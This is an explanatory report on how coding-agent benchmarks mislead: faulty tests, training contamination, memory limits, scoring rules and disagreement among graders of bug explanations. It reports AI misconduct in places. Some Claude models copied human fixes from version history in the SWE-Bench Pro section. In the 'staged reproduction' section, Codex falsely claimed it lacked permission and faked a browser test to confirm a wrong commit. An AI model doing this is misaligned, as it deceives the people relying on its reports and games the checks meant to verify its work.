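Asking the models to think first did not help much. When Mehta told GPT-5 to state its understanding of the bug before editing, its success rate rose from 44.4% to 46.0%. Telling it to write a failing test first gave a rate of 44.0%, although the number of tasks with five wrong fixes fell from 19 to 16. Claude's rate stayed at about 65% when it had to state its understanding first.

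A task with five wrong fixes adds nothing to a pass^k score, but it raises a score that measures only agreement. Rabanser and colleagues' formula gives GPT-5 the maximum consistency score on each of the 19 tasks where it produced five wrong fixes, so their measure needs a success rate beside it. A company that uses an agent in its daily work has a harder problem because, as Mehta notes, it rarely has a trustworthy test for each fix. It may see only that the agent finishes every job and gives the same answer when asked again. Five matching written explanations could easily persuade a reader who would have doubted a single one.

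The agents also tended to edit code that needed no changes. Mehta fixed the bugs in ten tasks in advance, then gave the models the original bug reports. They still edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of attempts, depending on the model. An unattended agent could therefore introduce new faults while handling bug reports that had already been resolved.

Flawed tasks may explain some of the repeated failures. Every model failed eight of the 50 tasks in every attempt, which Mehta attributes to issue descriptions that point away from the real fix. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in all of many attempts, the task is usually broken. On another 16 tasks, only one of the four models produced five wrong fixes, and those failures are harder to blame on the task.

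## The case that faulty tasks and setups matter more than chance

Flawed tasks, which may explain some of the repeated failures in Mehta's study, cause systematic error, which shifts a score in the same direction on every run. Run-to-run variation is random error, which averaging reduces. Critics of current benchmarks argue that the systematic errors are larger than the random ones, and that repeated runs only make a biased score more precise.

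### A benchmark with 50 faulty tasks

Suppose an agent's fixes are correct on 80% of a benchmark's 500 tasks. In 50 of them, the tests reject every correct fix because they check for a function name that the description never mentions. If those 50 tasks are as hard as the rest, the agent's score will average 72%. The table assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs, the median in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments.

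| Runs averaged | Standard error | 95% interval around a score of 72% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 69.1% to 74.9% |
| 10 | 0.5 points | 71.1% to 72.9% |
| 100 | 0.15 points | 71.7% to 72.3% |

More runs narrow the interval around 72%, but that score is still 8 points too low. Adding tasks doesn't help either if the benchmark's makers collect them the same way, because about a tenth of the new tasks will have the same fault.

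Tests can also be too weak. If another 50 tasks accept any fix, the agent's average rises to just 74%, because the agent gains only on tasks it would have failed. An agent whose fixes are correct on 20% of tasks would average 26% on the same benchmark. Together, the two kinds of fault make the strong agent look worse than it is and the weak agent look better.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

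OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, after auditing 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. It chose tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, so repeated runs helped to find suspicious tasks. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible.

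In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, the tests for a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses any other name fails with an import error. In 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. In one of these, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three problems in a single change, and the tests cover all three although the task describes only one. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

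The 59.4% applies only to tasks that had given o3 trouble. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, still well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI estimated in 2025. The true share may be higher. OpenAI's method of choosing tasks was poorly suited to finding weak tests, because o3 would usually have passed a task that accepts wrong fixes.

If no agent could pass any of the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, which would leave less than 3 points for further progress.

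### Answers in the training data

Some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. One of these tasks required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly request. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in a later version.

OpenAI attributes such successes to contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the benchmark's problems or solutions. To look for more contamination, it used GPT-5 to probe three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, on every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given the human fix and could adjust its prompts over 15 turns. For the strongest apparent cases, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the human fix or exact details of the description for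 some tasks. Given only the task's ID, Gemini described the Django username bug and its fix, including the change from `$` to `\Z`.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from that. The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Contamination could account for that whole rise, but only if earlier models had solved almost none of the 31. OpenAI doesn't report whether they had.

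### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from OpenAI, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. By that July, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways. In one review, agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the tests, inspected the surrounding code and studied how earlier attempts had failed. After several independent passes, a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before reading the filter's analysis.

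| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Share of benchmark with weak tests as the main fault | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The remaining faults were overly strict tests, descriptions that omitted requirements, and descriptions that pointed to the wrong behaviour. The engineers' choice of fault overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases.

Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher. It could also be lower if the engineers called sound tasks broken. OpenAI doesn't report mixing in unflagged tasks, which would have shown how often this happened.

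Agents can pass some broken tasks. The top-scoring model's 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, but the agents' review left at most 531 sound ones, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Weak tests explain at most about 30 of these. On the other 26 or more, the model met hidden or misleading requirements, perhaps by guessing well or having seen the answer.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, this model's success rate on the sound ones could be anywhere from 72% to 100%. But the 95% margin of error for a single run of 731 tasks at this model's score is at most ±2.9 points, even including chance in which tasks were chosen.

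OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks for either audit, so outsiders can't use them to recalculate the scores without the broken tasks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects to this and proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would record what reviewers removed, what unstated requirements the tests assume and how the makers checked for leaked answers. It would also include a second score on any cleaner set of tasks.

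Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE but disclosed nothing about how it had chosen or checked the tasks. However, a public audit trail could help later models pass, because a list of hidden requirements could end up in their training data.

### Tests that accept wrong fixes

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the opposite fault. They had GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks and ran these on both the human fix and the agents' fixes. Where the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had missed something.

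One task involved Seaborn, a charting library. A function that fits curves to data had to handle missing x or y values, but the original test covered only points missing both. An IBM agent's fix passed that test, although it produced an error when only x was missing.

In SWE-bench Verified, the researchers found 26 tasks with weak tests. Of the 584 agent fixes that had passed those tests, 92 were wrong. The program that reads the test results also sometimes mistook a comment for the name of a test, and correcting it exposed 79 wrong fixes. Allowing for overlap, agents had received credit for 169 wrong fixes.

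The corrections changed the positions of 11 of the 45 agents on the leaderboard. Amazon's agent had led with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven successes and devlo lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of 300 tasks, 18 of 44 agents changed position.

Correcting the 169 wrong fixes lowers scores by about 0.75 points per agent, half the typical standard deviation between runs. If Amazon and devlo each ran their agents once, chance alone could easily have produced the original 0.8-point gap. Yu and colleagues show that weak tests can change a leaderboard, but not that they matter more than chance. However, their count of wrong fixes is a minimum, because they could only check tasks that at least one agent had passed, and GPT-4o's extra tests may have missed some wrong fixes.

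Software projects may also reject fixes that pass the tests. METR (2026) asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review fixes for 95 tasks without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each fix. The maintainers would have rejected many fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. To account for inconsistent reviewing, METR compared these results with the maintainers' decisions on the original human fixes. Maintainers can reject working code for reasons such as style, so a rejection does not necessarily mean the tests were wrong. METR still considers benchmarks useful as one piece of evidence.

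### Scoring rules and the choice of tasks

A benchmark can also mislead through its scoring rule. Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench ranks agents by their "tasteful solve rate", which counts an attempt only if it passes every test and meets standards for quality and length. In *Bad benchmarks and evals*, Luu criticises the rule that a fix must be less than twice as long as the expert's.

For one task, the expert replaced a single line. Claude Opus 4.7 made what appears to be the same change but spread it over four lines for readability, and its fix didn't count as tasteful. Any agent that formats its code this way would be penalised again on repeated runs.

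The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. The table compares three models in the same harness. The "basic" rate counts every attempt that passes the tests.

| Model | Tasteful solve rate | Basic solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.8% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14.7% | 44.2% |

Both rates come from the same attempts, so the rule causes the reversal. The order on either measure could still change in another run, because each figure is based on only 95 attempts.

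Senior SWE-Bench uses a language model to judge quality, which adds both random and systematic error. Luu had the same judge regrade attempts by two models ten times, and its verdict differed from the official one 23% of the time. Averaging repeated verdicts can reduce that random error. But replacing the judge with GPT-5.6 Sol more than halved the number of fixes judged tasteful, and regrading can't show which judge is right.

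Luu argues that the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark unrelated to the model DeepSWE-preview, are unrepresentative. Over four attempts at each of the 113 tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 67% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54%. GPT-5.5 did better on 57 tasks and worse on 22, a difference far too large to be chance. But only four of those 79 tasks use Rust, the only language among them for which Luu often relies on agents, and only one of the four resembles Luu's recent work. The result may therefore be correct for these 113 tasks but still be a poor guide to which agent Luu should use.

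Luu also argues that the rankings don't match the experience of people whose judgement Luu trusts. This is weaker evidence because such impressions rarely come from controlled comparisons.

### The effect of memory limits

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic tested how much the computing environment alone can change a score by running Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Under the strictest setting, each container received exactly the recommended memory and processing power, and the system shut it down if it exceeded its limit. The score was 6 points higher under the most generous setting, which had no limit, than under the strictest. If the limits had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

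| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | no significant difference (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Preventing crashes explains little of the gain. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount eliminated most crashes, but the score hardly changed because most attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4 points. The agent could now install large software packages and run tests that needed a lot of memory.

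The memory limit can also favour one model over another. In a task about fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a strict limit, they run out of memory before they write any solution code. Others implement the mathematics with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench tasks with different amounts of memory, with ten attempts at each task. Scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Anthropic gives no significance test. If the attempts varied as much as DeepSWE-preview's and each setting had ten attempts per task, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.0 point. Chance could then explain the difference, but the score rose with each increase in memory, which makes a real effect more likely.

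Anthropic's staff also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly at busy times, but they didn't measure the effect. If the effect is real, ten runs on the same busy afternoon would all share the error. Running at different times would partly average it out, and Anthropic recommends spreading runs over several days. It also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings.

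### Leaving out tasks that fail to run

Some tasks don't run reliably on an evaluator's computers, for example because their tests need internet access or incompatible versions of software. Epoch AI therefore leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but all 500 for later models. A score on 477 tasks doesn't measure performance on the other 23, even if a chart shows it beside scores on the full set.

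The table shows how much this could matter for an agent that would solve 400 of the 500 tasks.

| Tasks used | Score if the agent would fail all excluded tasks | Score if it would solve all excluded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 489 | 81.8% | 79.6% |
| 484 | 82.6% | 79.3% |
| 477 | 83.9% | 79.0% |

The real effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out its 16 tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. At least one agent had solved 11 of the 16 elsewhere, so they aren't all unusually hard.

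Excluding tasks after an audit could introduce a larger bias. If OpenAI removed the 82 faulty tasks it found in SWE-bench Verified, it would mostly remove failures. Tasks that wrongly accept bad fixes would stay, since the audit wasn't designed to find them. The new score would be fairer to agents with correct fixes but could overstate how many fixes are correct.

### When a shared fault leaves the ranking intact

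Defenders of benchmarks can reply that most users want to know which agent is better, and that a fault shared by all agents may not affect the answer. The reply can be stated exactly. If f is the share of faulty tasks, s is an agent's pass rate on the sound tasks and b is its pass rate on the faulty ones, then

score = (1 − f)s + f·b

gap between agents A and B = (1 − f)(s_A − s_B) + f(b_A − b_B)

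If both agents have the same pass rate on the faulty tasks, the last term is zero and the better agent still leads on average. With 10% of tasks faulty, a true lead of 2 points shrinks to 1.8. Chance matters more in such a close comparison, since single runs would put the weaker agent ahead about one time in five. Yu and colleagues' results partly support the reply, since 34 of the 45 agents on SWE-bench Verified kept their positions.

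The reply fails if one agent does better on the faulty tasks for reasons unrelated to its ability to fix bugs. Suppose agent A leads agent B by 2 percentage points, or about eight tasks, on the 418 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI didn't find faulty. B would still come out ahead overall if it passed nine more of the 82 faulty tasks than A did. It could easily do so if it had seen as many answers in training as GPT-5.2 apparently had, and running both agents more times would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

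A setup fault can also help one agent more than another. SWE-Bench Pro gave agents each project's full version history, which included the human fix. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve, the company that made DeepSWE, found Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 cheating in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed, while most models ignored the history. If an agent copied the answer in 12% of its attempts and would have solved 60% of those tasks anyway, copying would raise its score by about 5 points. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions in this way. Epoch AI avoids the problem on SWE-bench Verified by deleting all history after the date of the original issue.

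Published scores from different companies are especially hard to compare because the companies may use different harnesses, memory limits and sets of tasks. Epoch AI found that its own February 2026 upgrade, which changed the harness, computing environment and token limits, raised scores significantly. It re-evaluated key models and removed the older results from its main chart.

The reply also weakens as agents master a benchmark. Once two agents pass nearly all the sound tasks, most of the remaining difference between their scores comes from the faulty ones. Shared faults are therefore most likely to distort the ranking at the top of an old leaderboard.

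A correct ranking also doesn't establish how capable an agent is. If OpenAI required a safeguard for any model that could solve 75% of a set of tasks, the agent in the first example would score 72% and would not trigger the requirement, even though it fixed 80% of the tasks correctly.

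## How graders judge a written explanation

A rule for judging explanations can reject correct ones or accept wrong ones, just as a test suite can with fixes. Evaluators use four main procedures. They check the location the agent names against a known one, compare the explanation with a reference answer, score it item by item against a rubric, or act on it and see what happens. Many benchmarks combine several of these.

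### A slow page and four explanations

An invented regression shows how the procedures differ. A company's report page sends 20 database queries at once, and each takes 100 milliseconds. The service has a pool of 20 open connections to the database, so the queries run side by side and the page loads in 100 milliseconds. After a routine update of the database library from version 4 to version 5, the page takes 400 milliseconds. Version 5 lowered the default pool size from 20 connections to 5, and the company's code never sets the size, so the queries now run in four batches of five.

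The reference answer states that version 5 cut the default pool size from 20 to 5, which makes 15 of the 20 queries wait. An agent attempts the task four times and gives four different answers:

- The complete answer: "Version 5 lowered the default pool size from 20 to 5. Fifteen of the page's queries now wait for a free connection."
- The leak answer: "Since version 5, the connection pool has been leaking connections, so queries wait for a free one."
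- The list: "The cause could be a missing index, a slow disk, network delay, the smaller default connection pool in version 5, or a larger report."
- The encryption answer: "Version 5 encrypts database traffic by default, and this slows every query."

The leak answer has the right component but the wrong mechanism. The encryption answer is plausible, because version 5 turned encryption on and the reference answer doesn't mention it, but encryption adds almost nothing to the loading time in this example.

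### Matching a named location

The easiest way to grade an explanation is to require the agent to name a file, commit or component in a fixed format. A program then compares the answer with the location of the known fault and gives the same result every time, but people must first decide which code counts as the cause.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 120 tasks of this kind for *DistDebug-Bench* from real failures in 11 distributed systems (programs that run across many machines). The agent receives a bug report and the code before the fix, and returns the blocks of code it identifies as faulty. Three annotators independently marked the faulty blocks for each bug, then reconciled their choices.

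The score depends heavily on how exact the match must be. GPT-6 Astra, the best model tested, found 86.1% of the right files on average, but only 72.6% of the right blocks and 58.2% of the right lines. In the slow-page example, a grader that checks only for the library's name would accept the complete, leak and encryption answers. A grader that checks for the connection pool would reject the encryption answer but still accept the leak answer, because it checks the location but not the mechanism.

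Naming more suspects also raises the chance of a match. Jiang and colleagues therefore report both precision, the share of named blocks that are right, and coverage, the share of right blocks that the agent named. GPT-5.5 named 3.6 blocks per diagnosis, with 70.0% coverage and 37.3% precision. Gemini 3.5 Flash named 1.4, with 50.8% coverage and 54.5% precision. The list of five suspects would have 100% coverage and 20% precision, so it would pass a rule based on coverage alone.

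Location matching can also reject a sound explanation. An agent might blame the company's own configuration file for never setting a pool size, which is defensible but names a different file. Jiang and colleagues audited 20 of GPT-5.4's diagnoses that had scored zero, without showing the reviewers the scores. Sixteen were wrong or incomplete. The other four correctly reconstructed the failure but blamed a different point where a developer could have intervened. A broader check suggests that such cases lower agents' scores only slightly on this benchmark. In a sample of 92 attempts, two AI reviewers agreed that the agent had correctly located only 4.5% of the blocks it was marked as missing, and crediting those would raise coverage by 2.3 points.

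A component may have several names, so *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) instructs its LLM judge to count any listed alias of the faulty component as correct.

### Comparing with a reference answer

A person or an LLM judge can instead compare the explanation with the reference answer and decide whether they describe the same cause. This can distinguish the complete answer from the leak answer. *BenchTrace* (2026), which tests whether models can diagnose other agents' failures, has its judge score each diagnosis from 0 to 2. A diagnosis scores 2 if it gives the same root cause as the reference, 1 if it identifies the right general area but not the specific cause, and 0 if it describes a different failure or is vague. On this scale, the complete answer would score 2, the leak answer 1 and the encryption answer 0.

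It's unclear what score the list should get on this scale, because it includes the right cause but doesn't choose it. Evaluators can avoid this problem by asking the agent to rank the possible causes. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of failures in cloud systems, reports separate results for the agent's top hypothesis and its top three. The right cause, the connection pool, is fourth on the list, so the list would fail on both measures if its order were a ranking.

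A grader who has only the reference answer can't tell whether it is complete. If encryption had caused half the delay, an answer that blamed encryption would deserve some credit, but a grader comparing it with the reference would give it none. Task makers need to rule out other causes before anyone uses the reference for grading.

*FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) did this for 200 network troubleshooting tasks. In 72 of them, a user's ticket reports a fault in a network that the researchers had verified as healthy, so the correct answer is that nothing is wrong. The three agents often disproved the user's complaint but then kept looking until they found a real but harmless condition to blame, much as the encryption answer does. They reported a fault in 11% to 24% of the cases they answered. A judge without a verified reference could easily have accepted some of those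 explanations, because the conditions they described were real.

### Splitting one judgement into many

A rubric replaces one large judgement with several smaller ones. The most elaborate example is *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Experts needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt, so the researchers worked with an author of each paper to break its replication into a tree of requirements.

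Each tree starts with the replication as a whole, which is divided into the paper's main contributions and then into increasingly specific requirements. The researchers kept dividing until an expert who knew the paper could check each remaining requirement in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in 8,316 such requirements, or about 416 per paper. The judge marks each one as passed or failed, and each item higher in the tree receives the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

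Suppose a paper has two contributions, with weights of 3 and 1. If an agent meets half of the equally weighted requirements for the first contribution and all of those for the second, it scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/4, or 62.5%. If the contributions had equal weights, it would score 75%. The tree makes each verdict easier, but someone still has to choose the weights.

PaperBench's requirements also call for different kinds of evidence. Some are met if the code looks correct, some if it ran, and others if the results match the paper's. Before grading, the evaluator copies the agent's work to a fresh machine and runs it there, so the judge can distinguish results the code produced from results the agent wrote in by hand. A debugging rubric could similarly require the agent to name the changed setting, show that the service was using it, and show that changing it back restored the old speed.

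An LLM judge based on o3-mini grades the requirements one at a time and costs about $66 per attempt. Its F1 score against human graders was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of true passes it found. Each rubric took several weeks to write, so this approach is hard to extend to hundreds of bugs.

Rubrics for diagnosis are usually much shorter. *Leveraging Resolved Incident History for LLM-Assisted Software Bug Diagnosis* (2026) scores four qualities at 0, 0.5 or 1: whether the cause is right, whether the fix is right, whether the evidence supports the claims, and whether the answer names specific files or settings. An answer with the wrong cause and the wrong fix can still earn 2 points out of 4 if it cites real evidence and is specific. Reports should therefore give the score for the cause alongside the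 total.

Tseng and colleagues try to prevent this by giving diagnostic accuracy 70% of the outcome score and the quality of the explanation 30%. They state that a correct diagnosis always outranks an incorrect one. Their worked example, about a computer with a wrong network setting, has three required items and one bonus item for explaining the effect. Required items earn proportional credit, so an answer that met two of them and the bonus would score 0.77, while one that met all three but missed the bonus would score 0.70. The claim therefore holds when the incorrect diagnosis meets none of the required items, but apparently not when it is partly right.

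Graders also score reasoning separately, by checking the agent's claims against its record of tool calls and their outputs. On the healthy networks, SADE had the highest average reasoning score of the three agents, 0.93 out of 1, but it also reported nonexistent faults most often. An agent can use evidence carefully and still reach a wrong conclusion, so a rubric that gave most of its points for use of evidence would have favoured the least accurate agent on those tasks.

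### Acting on the explanation

An explanation usually implies that some change would remove the problem, and an evaluator can test the explanation by making that change. Setting the pool size to 20 brings the slow page back to 100 milliseconds. Turning encryption off leaves it at about 400, and so does restarting the service to clear the supposed leak. Checking the list of possible causes takes up to five tests, one of which succeeds. This method doesn't depend on the reference answer, and it can show when that answer is wrong.

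The test has to change only the cause given in the explanation. Going back to version 4 of the library would also restore the old speed, but that result would fit the complete, leak and encryption answers equally well, because version 5 is the cause in all three. Storing a finished copy of the report would make the page fast without fixing the cause. A correct explanation can also fail the test if someone implements the fix incorrectly, and some failures in distributed systems are too hard to reproduce for a test to be practical.

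In a pilot on six bugs, Jiang and colleagues tried a version of this procedure by passing diagnoses to a separate repair agent. The agent edited the faulty block in 50.0% of its attempts with high-coverage diagnoses, 11.1% with no diagnosis, and 0% with low-coverage ones. A bad diagnosis may therefore be worse than none, though six bugs are too few to establish this. They also measured only whether the agent edited the right block, which is easier than fixing the bug.

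In FaulT-Bench, an LLM judge compares the proposed repair with the expected one and awards 0, 0.5 or 1. The benchmark doesn't run the repair, so one that reads well but fails in practice could get full marks. The benchmark's networks run real routing software, so applying and testing the proposed repairs seems feasible.

### A staged reproduction

A test that the agent runs itself is much weaker evidence, as Luu found in mid-2025. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026), Luu describes giving Codex a range of dates and asking which commit had introduced a user interface bug. Codex first named a commit from outside the range, then at least one other that was obviously wrong, and finally a plausible one. When Luu asked it to prove or disprove its theory, Codex reported that it had written a test and that the test confirmed the commit.

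Luu then asked for a video of the fault in the full development environment. Codex falsely said it lacked permission and offered a video made with Playwright, a browser automation tool. The video showed the feature working before the commit and failing after it. Luu still had doubts, tried both versions by hand, and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result.

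A benchmark that recorded the true commit would have exposed the error immediately, but Luu, like most people with a new bug, had no reference answer. A judge that rewarded explanations for citing evidence would probably have scored this one highly. Even the agent's log might not have helped, because it would have shown a real test and its result, and the judge would have had to notice that the test didn't use the real application. Luu's check worked because it took place in an environment the agent didn't control.

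PaperBench gets some of the same protection by running the agent's script on a fresh machine. But the agent still writes that script, so the judge has to read it as well as its output. For bug reports, Luu now has independent agents check each reproduction repeatedly, with some reviewing the test code and others the video. Luu says this substantially reduces false reports, but gives no figures.

### How the pass rule changes pass@1

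The four answers to the slow-page task can receive very different scores. Under a strict rule, an answer passes only if it commits to the right cause and mechanism. Under a looser rule, it passes if it would unblock the engineer. OpenAI used the looser rule when it analysed its 41 research bugs by task length. The rubric here gives 2 points for naming version 5 as the trigger, 1 for naming the connection pool, 4 for stating that the default size fell, 2 for explaining that queries wait, and 1 for committing to a single cause.

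| Answer | Strict rule | Would it unblock the engineer? | Rubric points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Pass | Pass | 10 of 10 |
| Leak | Fail | Pass | 6 of 10 |
| List | Fail | Pass | 7 of 10 |
| Encryption | Fail | Fail | 3 of 10 |
| Estimated pass@1 | 25% | 75% | 25%, 50% or 75% |

The leak answer passes the looser rule because an engineer who opened the pool's settings would probably notice the small size. The list passes because one of its five suspects leads to the fix. A generous grader might even pass the encryption answer, reasoning that an engineer who looked up the defaults that changed in version 5 would find the pool size among them, and pass@1 would then be 100%.

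The rubric's result depends on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 8 points, only the complete answer passes and pass@1 is 25%. It rises to 50% with a pass mark of 7 and to 75% with a pass mark of 6. Averaging the points without a pass mark gives 65%, but this is a partial-credit score, not a probability of success. OpenAI nevertheless labelled its December 2025 results on ten PaperBench papers "pass@1", without mentioning a pass mark.

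As on Senior SWE-Bench, the choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent always submits a list of suspects that includes the true cause, while another gives a complete answer half the time and a wrong one, like the encryption answer, the other half. The second agent leads 50% to 0% under the strict rule, but the first leads 100% to 50% under the looser one. Evaluators should choose the rule before they see the answers so they can't pick the one that favours the agent they prefer.

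### Twelve incidents with driverless trucks

Even a rule agreed on in advance leaves room for judgement. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, tested a multi-agent system on 12 past software incidents with Volvo's driverless mining trucks. For each incident, the system produced a timeline of events and three ranked hypotheses about the cause.

Two engineers from the team responsible for the software rated the results independently. They could see the real fix but not how the system had ranked its hypotheses. Each engineer rated the correctness of all 36 hypotheses and the usefulness and clutter of each of the 12 timelines, for a total of 60 ratings. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, made the same 60 ratings under the same instructions.

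The correctness scale had five levels:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The right defect and the right mechanism |
| 4 | The right defect, but an incomplete or partly wrong mechanism |
| 3 | A real contributing factor or the right subsystem, but not the defect |
| 2 | A plausible but wrong defect, or a restatement of the symptom |
| 1 | Unrelated to the failure |

A hypothesis counted as correct if it scored 4 or more, since a fix based on it would go in the right place. A case counted as solved if any of the three hypotheses was correct. Seegers and colleagues report the ranks for each case, so readers can also count how many cases the system would have solved with its first hypothesis alone.

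| Rater | Solved, any of three hypotheses | Solved, first hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 9 of 12 (75%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Expert 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5 of 12 (42%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

The same output could score from 17% to 75%, depending on the rater and on how many hypotheses count. With only 12 incidents, any of these scores would be a rough guide to how the system performs on new ones. But the choice of incidents can't explain the gap between the experts, because both rated the same hypotheses. A study with only one of these experts would have reported either 33% or 75%, and readers could not have known about the other score.

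Seegers and colleagues measured agreement in three ways. The first was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The version they used counts small disagreements less than large ones. They also counted how often ratings of the hypotheses were identical and how often verdicts on whether a case was solved matched.

| Pair of raters | Alpha, correctness | Identical ratings | Same verdict on the case |
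|---|---|---|---|
| Experts 1 and 2 | 0.33 | 31% | 7 of 12 |
| Expert 1 and GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.41 | 25% | 8 of 12 |
| Expert 1 and Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.63 | 28% | 12 of 12 |
| Expert 2 and GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.45 | 39% | 9 of 12 |
| Expert 2 and Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 | 31% | 7 of 12 |

The experts mainly differed in strictness. Expert 2 accepted nothing that Expert 1 rejected, and rated the hypotheses 0.47 points lower on average. In one incident, a restart reset a truck's rollover guard, which then reported a safe angle until a timer ran out. The truck finished dumping its load during that time. The system's first hypothesis described this mechanism. Expert 1 rated it 4, which counted as solving the case, while Expert 2 rated it 3, which did not.

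The LLM judges' ratings don't show which expert was right. Claude Sonnet 5's judgements matched Expert 1's on every case, but it had also generated the hypotheses, and language models can favour their own output. GPT-5.6 Terra's judgements were closer to those of the stricter expert. The experts agreed with each other more on the timelines, with an alpha of 0.58 for usefulness and 0.44 for clutter. Claude Sonnet 5's alpha with each expert on clutter was well below zero.

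Grading by whether the system named the right location would have avoided these disagreements but given different verdicts. In 10 of the 12 cases, the system named a file that the real fix had changed. Expert 1 accepted a similar number, 9, but they weren't all the same cases. In three cases, the system named the right file or module and both experts rejected all of its explanations. In another, both experts accepted its first hypothesis, although none of its three hypotheses matched the location of the fix, which was spread over 17 files.

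## How far graders agree and how their errors move a score

The two engineers who rated explanations of truck failures agreed on 7 of 12 cases. They would have agreed on about 5 by chance, given how often each passed a case. Checks of LLM judges also need to account for chance agreement, especially on hard benchmarks, where it is high because nearly every answer fails.

### Agreement beyond chance

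Raw agreement is the share of answers on which two graders give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the raw agreement. Pe is the agreement the graders would reach if each kept their own pass rate but assigned passes at random. For the two engineers, Po is 58%, Pe is 42%, and kappa is 0.29.

Krippendorff's alpha, the measure used in the truck study, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike kappa in its basic form, it can handle more than two graders and missing ratings. For two graders and pass-or-fail verdicts, alpha and kappa are almost the same.

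In each row of this table, two graders judge 100 answers and disagree on 10 of them.

| Passes given by each grader | Both pass | Only one passes | Both fail | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 85 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 90% | −0.05 | −0.05 |

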